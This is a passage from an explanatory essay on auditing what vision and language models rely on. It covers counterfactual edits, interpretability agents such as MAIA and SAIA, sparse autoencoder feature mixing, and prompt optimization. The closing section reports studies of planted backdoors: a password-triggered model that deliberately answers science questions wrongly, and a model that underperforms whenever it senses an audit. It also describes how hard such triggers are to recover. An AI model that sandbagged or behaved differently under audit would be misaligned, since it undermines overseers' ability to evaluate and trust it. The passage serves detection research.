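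Traces of an erased object make the model look less reliant on that object than it is. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) erases vehicles from driving footage and discards any edit that still reveals the vehicle, such as one that leaves the red glare of its taillights on the road. A few fingers left on the bar would likewise reveal the arm.

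The opposite error occurs when the model reacts to a flaw left by the edit, such as a smudge or a seam. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a dataset of scenes with replaced objects, controls for this by including versions in which the original object is removed and another of the same kind is painted in. In the invented example, suppose the dumbbell photograph scores 0.88 after the auditor removes the arm and paints in another. Then the editing accounts for 0.06 of the arm's apparent effect of 0.33, and a better estimate of that effect is 0.88 − 0.61, or 0.27.

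Generators that fill the gap add their own associations. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned fillers for this reason, since one might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editing relies on correlations in the generator's training data, so even a minor edit can change things the instruction didn't mention. An editor instructed to remove the arm may also remove the gym, and the auditor would then attribute the gym's effect to the arm.

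Repeating the edits with a different generator partly checks whether a result depends on the generator used. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes with a diffusion-based editor, then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with an older GAN-based one. The main finding, a gap between how people and vision-language models describe the scenes, remained. The GAN-based editor shares fewer tendencies with the first editor than another diffusion model would, though both were trained on photographs.

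Even a perfect pair of images shows the effect in only one scene. Cohen and colleagues examined two faces that their classifier had labelled "pointy nose". The edit that reduced the pointy nose also reduced the smile in one face but not in the other. The arm's effect could likewise be 0.33 in a dim gym and almost zero on white catalogue paper, where the dumbbell is easy to see. To estimate the average effect, the auditor needs many photographs from the setting where the model will be used, and should look at the spread as well as the mean.

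### From a suspicion to a test

An auditor has to suspect that the arm matters before testing the model on photographs with the arm removed. SPIRE avoids this requirement only for objects that annotators have already outlined. Other tools search for candidate cues. *SPELUNKA* (2026), for instance, uses captions and a language model to look for unexpected associations in models that take both images and text. Feature visualization can also suggest candidates, and its weaknesses matter less for this purpose. If a picture of "dumbbell" contains an arm because the generator tends to add arms, the edited photographs will show no effect and the auditor will have lost only a few hours. Missing a cue is more serious, because nobody will test a cue that the picture leaves out.

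Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated both halves. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a model that can read images and write code. It can look up the 15 ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a unit, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to each. It usually forms a guess from the photographs, then tests it with experiments such as putting antelope horns on a horse. MAIA described units less accurately when the researchers removed either the photographs or the generated images.

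"A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent" tests whether MAIA can find spurious features using Spawrious, a set of synthetic images in which each of four dog breeds appears with one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. MAIA examined the 50 most informative units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new output layer was then trained on those 22 units alone, using the original biased data.

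| Units that feed the last layer | Balanced data used? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | No | 73.1% |
| 50 most informative | No | 77.9% |
| 22 at random from the 50 | No | 70.5% |
| 22 most informative | No | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | No | 83.7% |
| 22 most informative | Yes | 86.5% |

MAIA's choice of 22 units beat the other sets of 22 chosen without balanced data by a wide margin, and came within three points of what balanced data achieved. This is good evidence that its experiments separated dogs from backgrounds better than chance. We still don't know how many of the 22 units ignore the background, or how many good ones MAIA rejected. The backgrounds in Spawrious are also large and obvious, and MAIA only had to judge whether particular units depended on the background, not find an unknown fault.

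MAIA made mistakes that a human auditor would recognize. It looked for evidence that confirmed its first guess and drew conclusions from too few images. Its image tools sometimes failed to follow instructions, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements rather than removals, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. They also warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem isn't evidence that there is none.

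*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, SAIA, that tries to correct the first of these faults by testing its own conclusions. SAIA generates ten images of the object with the suspected cue and ten without. If the model's scores for the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA revises its hypothesis and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

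Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with known cues, each made from an object detector whose score drops when the cue is missing. They used a language model to judge which method's conclusions were closer to the truth. Where the cue was strong, it chose SAIA's over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The difference was clearer for ten other models with two cues each. When a model needed both cues, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, and a version of MAIA found both in none. When either cue was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five, and MAIA again in none. Li and colleagues think that the agent stops once it has found one cue that works. A picture of the best input for $\max(3o, 2c)$ misses $c$ in much the same way.

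The benchmark's models always give a low score when the object is missing. The benchmark therefore can't test whether an agent would discover the most harmful kind of cue, one that is enough to produce the label without the object, such as a feeder that makes a model predict "hummingbird" when there is no bird.

SAIA also examined two models that people use in practice. It reported that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians, and that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers. Li and colleagues then checked these claims on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. CLIP's average score for teachers was 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere, which is much less convincing. Neither comparison used matched pairs of photographs. People on a crosswalk are often in plain view, while people elsewhere may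 be small or half hidden behind cars, so the crosswalk may not explain all of the difference in YOLOv8's scores. Painting out the stripes under the same pedestrians would show how much of it the crosswalk explains.

Both agents ran on models that are now well behind the best, so an agent built on a current model would probably reason better. The approach is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name visual concepts after at most 25 rounds of experiments. *UNMASK* (2026) divides the work the same way for text classifiers, with one language model proposing cues and another editing the text.

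Better reasoning won't remove the image generator's biases, however. Li and colleagues gave SAIA a "tie" detector that relied on the wearer being a man. Their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie, and SAIA needed more rounds to find the cue when the generator's bias matched the detector's. It still found the cue, sometimes by editing real photographs when the generator didn't produce the images it needed. An agent that audits the "dumbbell" class should probably start by editing real photographs of held dumbbells, using a careful method to remove the arm.

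## Do the same problems arise for sparse autoencoder features and language models?

Agents such as MAIA examine a network one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a neuron in an early layer of Pythia-12B that responds strongly to numbered list items, to the word "depending", and perhaps to words for components such as "modules" and "subsystem". An auditor would struggle to name such a neuron, let alone decide whether it represents an object or the object's usual context.

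The usual explanation is superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the directions overlap a little. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons, mainly using sparse autoencoders.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained on the activations of the network under study. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$:

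$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, which penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one concept, but the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features.

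### How two concepts end up in one feature

When concepts occur together, a sparse autoencoder can lower its loss by mixing them in one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this in *Feature Hedging* with two concepts and an autoencoder that has room for only one feature.

Suppose a network represents dumbbells and arms along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and that arms appear only with dumbbells. Let $p_d$ be the share of photographs with a dumbbell alone and $p_b$ the share with both. The autoencoder's one feature has the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so $\theta = 0$ is a pure dumbbell feature. If it uses the same direction to read and rebuild the activations, and has no constants, its average reconstruction error is

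$$E(\theta) = p_d \sin^2\theta + p_b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2p_b / p_d$. This is zero only if dumbbells never appear with arms. The table uses the probabilities from Chanin and colleagues' example.

| Dumbbell alone | Dumbbell with arm | Best feature (dumbbell, arm) | Error of best feature | Error of pure dumbbell feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.070 | 0.100 |
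| 10% | 30% | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.046 | 0.300 |

When most dumbbells come with an arm, the best single feature a sparse autoencoder can learn contains almost as much arm as dumbbell, even though the network represents the two separately. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it if arms appear only with dumbbells, because adding some arm to the feature doesn't make it active in any more photographs. In experiments where the second concept sometimes appeared alone, a strong enough penalty did keep it out of the feature. If two concepts tend not to appear together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

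A wider autoencoder hedges less but can have a different fault, absorption. If arms appear only with dumbbells, the autoencoder can use one feature for a dumbbell without an arm and another for a dumbbell with an arm, so that each photograph needs one active feature instead of two. An auditor who found the "dumbbell with arm" feature might wrongly conclude that the network had a special concept for held dumbbells.

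To look for hedging in autoencoders trained on real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature contained part of a concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. They found much more of this change in narrow autoencoders, but some remained even with 65,536 features. One added feature came to respond to CSS, the code that sets a web page's appearance. The old feature that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link a page to its CSS. This is much like a dumbbell feature losing the arm it contained once arms have their own feature.

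Limiting how many features can be active at once causes similar mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. When they allowed only five active features, every feature mixed correlated concepts. The mixed features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Researchers often choose between autoencoders by comparing reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders for language models allow too few active features, and they suggest training several with different limits and looking for the one whose feature directions overlap least.

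### Does the mixture belong to the model?

A mixed feature can also be an accurate description of the network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, with far fewer dimensions than there were words. When the networks had very few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights, they gave related directions to words that occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had reported that correlated concepts sometimes merge into one inside a small network. If dumbbells and arms have merged, no autoencoder can separate them.

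An auditor can't tell where the mixture arose by examining the feature alone. For example, under the earlier toy model's limit on contrast, the picture that most activates the feature (0.76, 0.65) from the table contains dumbbell and arm in almost equal amounts. Adding an arm to a photograph of a dumbbell also raises the feature's activation, from 0.76 to 1.41. Both results describe the feature correctly, but the classifier takes the network's original activations as input. The arm has its own direction there, and the classifier may not use that direction at all.

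The auditor therefore has to measure the class score as well. If erasing the arm lowers the feature's activation but leaves the dumbbell logit unchanged, the classifier isn't relying on the arm in that photograph. To find the source of the mixture, the auditor can train a wider autoencoder or allow more active features. If the arm then gets its own feature, the first autoencoder caused the mixture. If it doesn't, the mixture may be in the network, or the new autoencoder may still be too small.

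### Names taken from the strongest examples

An autoencoder produces features without names, so researchers usually name each feature after what its most strongly activating inputs have in common. Those inputs come from a particular dataset with its own typical contexts.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be for neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked what songs meant. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The network was the same each time, but someone who looked at only one of these sets would have found a clear name for the neuron.

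The researchers then had two people look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences, drawn from four datasets.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average across the datasets. The result for random directions is more worrying, since nobody has a reason to think a random direction represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this result by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top ten come from a different group of neighbours in each dataset. The patterns found also depend on the annotators,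 some of whom found them far more readily than others.

These tests didn't include sparse autoencoder features, which may be more consistent but are named the same way. A feature for dumbbells will probably look like "dumbbell with arm" in photographs from a gym and like "dumbbell" in a shop catalogue. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets. For context cues, the second dataset helps most if the object and the cue appear separately in it.

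### What makes a vision feature respond

For image models, researchers often also mark the patches of a photograph where a feature is most active. These patches may not contain what the feature is responding to, because a vision transformer passes information between patches. For example, a patch of floor may have a high activation because of something elsewhere in the picture.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found such a case in a CLIP model, described in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but an attribution method that traced the activation back to the input pointed to spilled pills. They report that the feature responds only when the pills appear with a frowning face. If a classifier used this feature to recognize despair, the pills would be a context cue, and an auditor who looked only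 at the most active patch would miss them.

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the most active patches and the patches that attribution identified were rare in early layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. These judgments were subjective, and attribution methods can mark things that a model ignores. But they also started from a blank image and added patches of the photograph in order of importance, ranked either by attribution or by activation. The feature's activation recovered faster with the attribution ranking. That test measures the network's response directly, although a mostly blank image is unlike anything the network normally processes. Erasing only the pills from the photograph would test more directly whether the feature depends on them.

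Marking patches can't separate properties that always occur in the same place. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to separate them by raising or lowering one feature inside the network and viewing the result with a decoder, a model that turns activations back into an image. The photographs that most strongly activated one bird feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white in the decoded image.

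To measure whether this helps, they showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features for each dataset, then asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The two photographs activated the feature to very different degrees but were similar overall, which makes the task harder than choosing between unrelated photographs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for features of DINOv3.

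| Evidence about the feature | NABirds (birds) | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photographs that strongly activate it | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strong photographs and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strong and weak photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

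The edited images helped a little on birds and cars but slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Adding photographs that hardly activate the feature helped more on all four datasets and takes almost no extra effort. On every dataset, the written descriptions did worse than the strongly activating photographs they were based on, which is a reason to be cautious about lists of named features.

The edits were also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues changed a single patch feature, its measured response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder is a learned image model, so it may also add its own context, as the generators used for feature visualization do.

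### Acting on an agent's judgment of X-ray features

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a language model can sort features into medical evidence and spurious cues, and whether acting on its answers improves a classifier. The study uses chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize patients who are already being treated, which is of little use for finding untreated patients.

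Half of the 1,152 training images had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half had neither, so the drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax in the training images. The researchers kept an existing X-ray model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the same model and selected the 120 features that best separated the two classes.

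Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each of the 120 features from 0 to 10 under two instructions. The first was to judge whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. The second was to judge whether it marked anything that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 features scored at least 8. Those 38 included features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border, as well as drains. The agent never saw labels for drains, but they are a well-known spurious cue in this task, so it may have relied on prior knowledge of what to look for.

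To act on these scores, the researchers ranked X-rays by how strongly they activated the selected features. They paired high-ranked with low-ranked images of the same class and used the differences between them to find directions for the suspected cues. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on its reliance on those directions. For one direction $v$, the simplest version of the penalty is

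$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\nabla s(z)\cdot v\big)^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the list of activations and $s$ the classifier's score. TCAV uses the same product of gradient and direction but keeps only its sign, whereas this penalty grows with its size.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on data with drains balanced across the classes gave 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% with directions from either set of scores. Acting on the agent's judgments therefore improved the classifier, and the general instruction worked about as well as the one that mentioned tubes. However, each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and a small lead over balanced training could easily be due to chance.

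Although the agent didn't see the labels, the method relied on information about drains. The researchers built the directions from 600 X-rays balanced for both pneumothorax and drains, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. In the original training images, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, so two images from the same class couldn't have differed in whether a drain was present. An auditor would need to find images that show the disease without a drain or a drain without the disease.

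In the same paper, Fel, Kowal and colleagues trained DINOv2, a vision model, on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background, then used MACO to visualize the two class outputs. The pictures mostly showed branches and water after ordinary training, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, but showed birds after training with penalties for relying on the background. Under one of the penalties, the background could still be read from the network's activations, so the pictures seem to have shown what the classifier relied on rather than everything the network represented. These are a few examples from a network that relied almost completely on the background, and nobody judged the pictures without knowing which network had produced them.

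### Searching for prompts instead of pictures

For text, activation maximization means searching for a prompt that strongly activates a neuron, feature or output word. With images, an optimizer can follow the gradient in small steps because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no token lies halfway between "dumbbell" and "barbell". Earlier researchers optimized the continuous numbers that represent tokens inside the model and then chose the nearest real tokens, but this step could lose most of the activation.

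Thompson and colleagues instead use the gradient to guess which replacements might help, and then test them. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the prompt

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\left[f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation, $n$ the number of tokens, and $p$ the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The second term favours fluent text, since without it the search produces gibberish. The program keeps eight prompts, each for a different value of $\lambda$. In each of 300 rounds it makes 32 copies of every prompt with one token replaced, and keeps the best for each $\lambda$.

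The fluency term works like a strong image prior. A language model has learned which words go together, so "lifting" may appear beside "dumbbell" because it makes the sentence more natural, even if it doesn't affect the feature's activation. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements for each token and record how far the activation falls, which is similar to erasing the arm from a picture.

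The search found that one neuron in Pythia-12B responds to "for example" and "i.e.", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes. But the neuron also responded more weakly to many unrelated prompts, which you would miss by looking only at the strongest ones. A single run can also miss a lot, since the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 random starts. One reason is that the search replaces one token at a time, which makes it hard to find improvements that require changing two together.

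Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, applied the method to 205 sparse autoencoder features from two language models. They compared only reasonably fluent text. For 95.1% of the features, the search found text that produced a stronger activation than the best dataset examples. It beat prompts written by GPT-4o for 97.3%, although GPT-4o was given the dataset examples and a description of each feature. They also improved the search by having a language model periodically rewrite several tokens at once.

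Some of these prompts corrected feature names by removing some of the context inherited from the dataset. The strongest dataset examples for one feature were mostly about recent celebrities, but prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading automatic description and responded mostly to the number "1".

There is little evidence that feature visualization finds spurious cues in a language model's behaviour. Graham and colleagues come closest to providing it, using planted triggers such as a password that makes a model deliberately answer science questions wrongly. They searched for prompts that made the wrong answers more likely. When the password was the single token "flower", 5.1% of the prompts contained it. They never recovered passwords of two or three tokens. A two-token password is like the toy network $\min(3o, 3c)$,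 which needs both object and context. If a prompt contains neither token, adding just one does not make the wrong answers more likely, so the search does not favour prompts that contain it.

A broader trigger was also hard to find. One model gave wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it, and no prompt from the search resembled the real triggers. The search worked far better when the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect this trigger from the model's activations and then maximized activation along the classifier's direction. Nearly all of the resulting prompts produced the wrong answers. But the classifier needed examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown cue wouldn't have.
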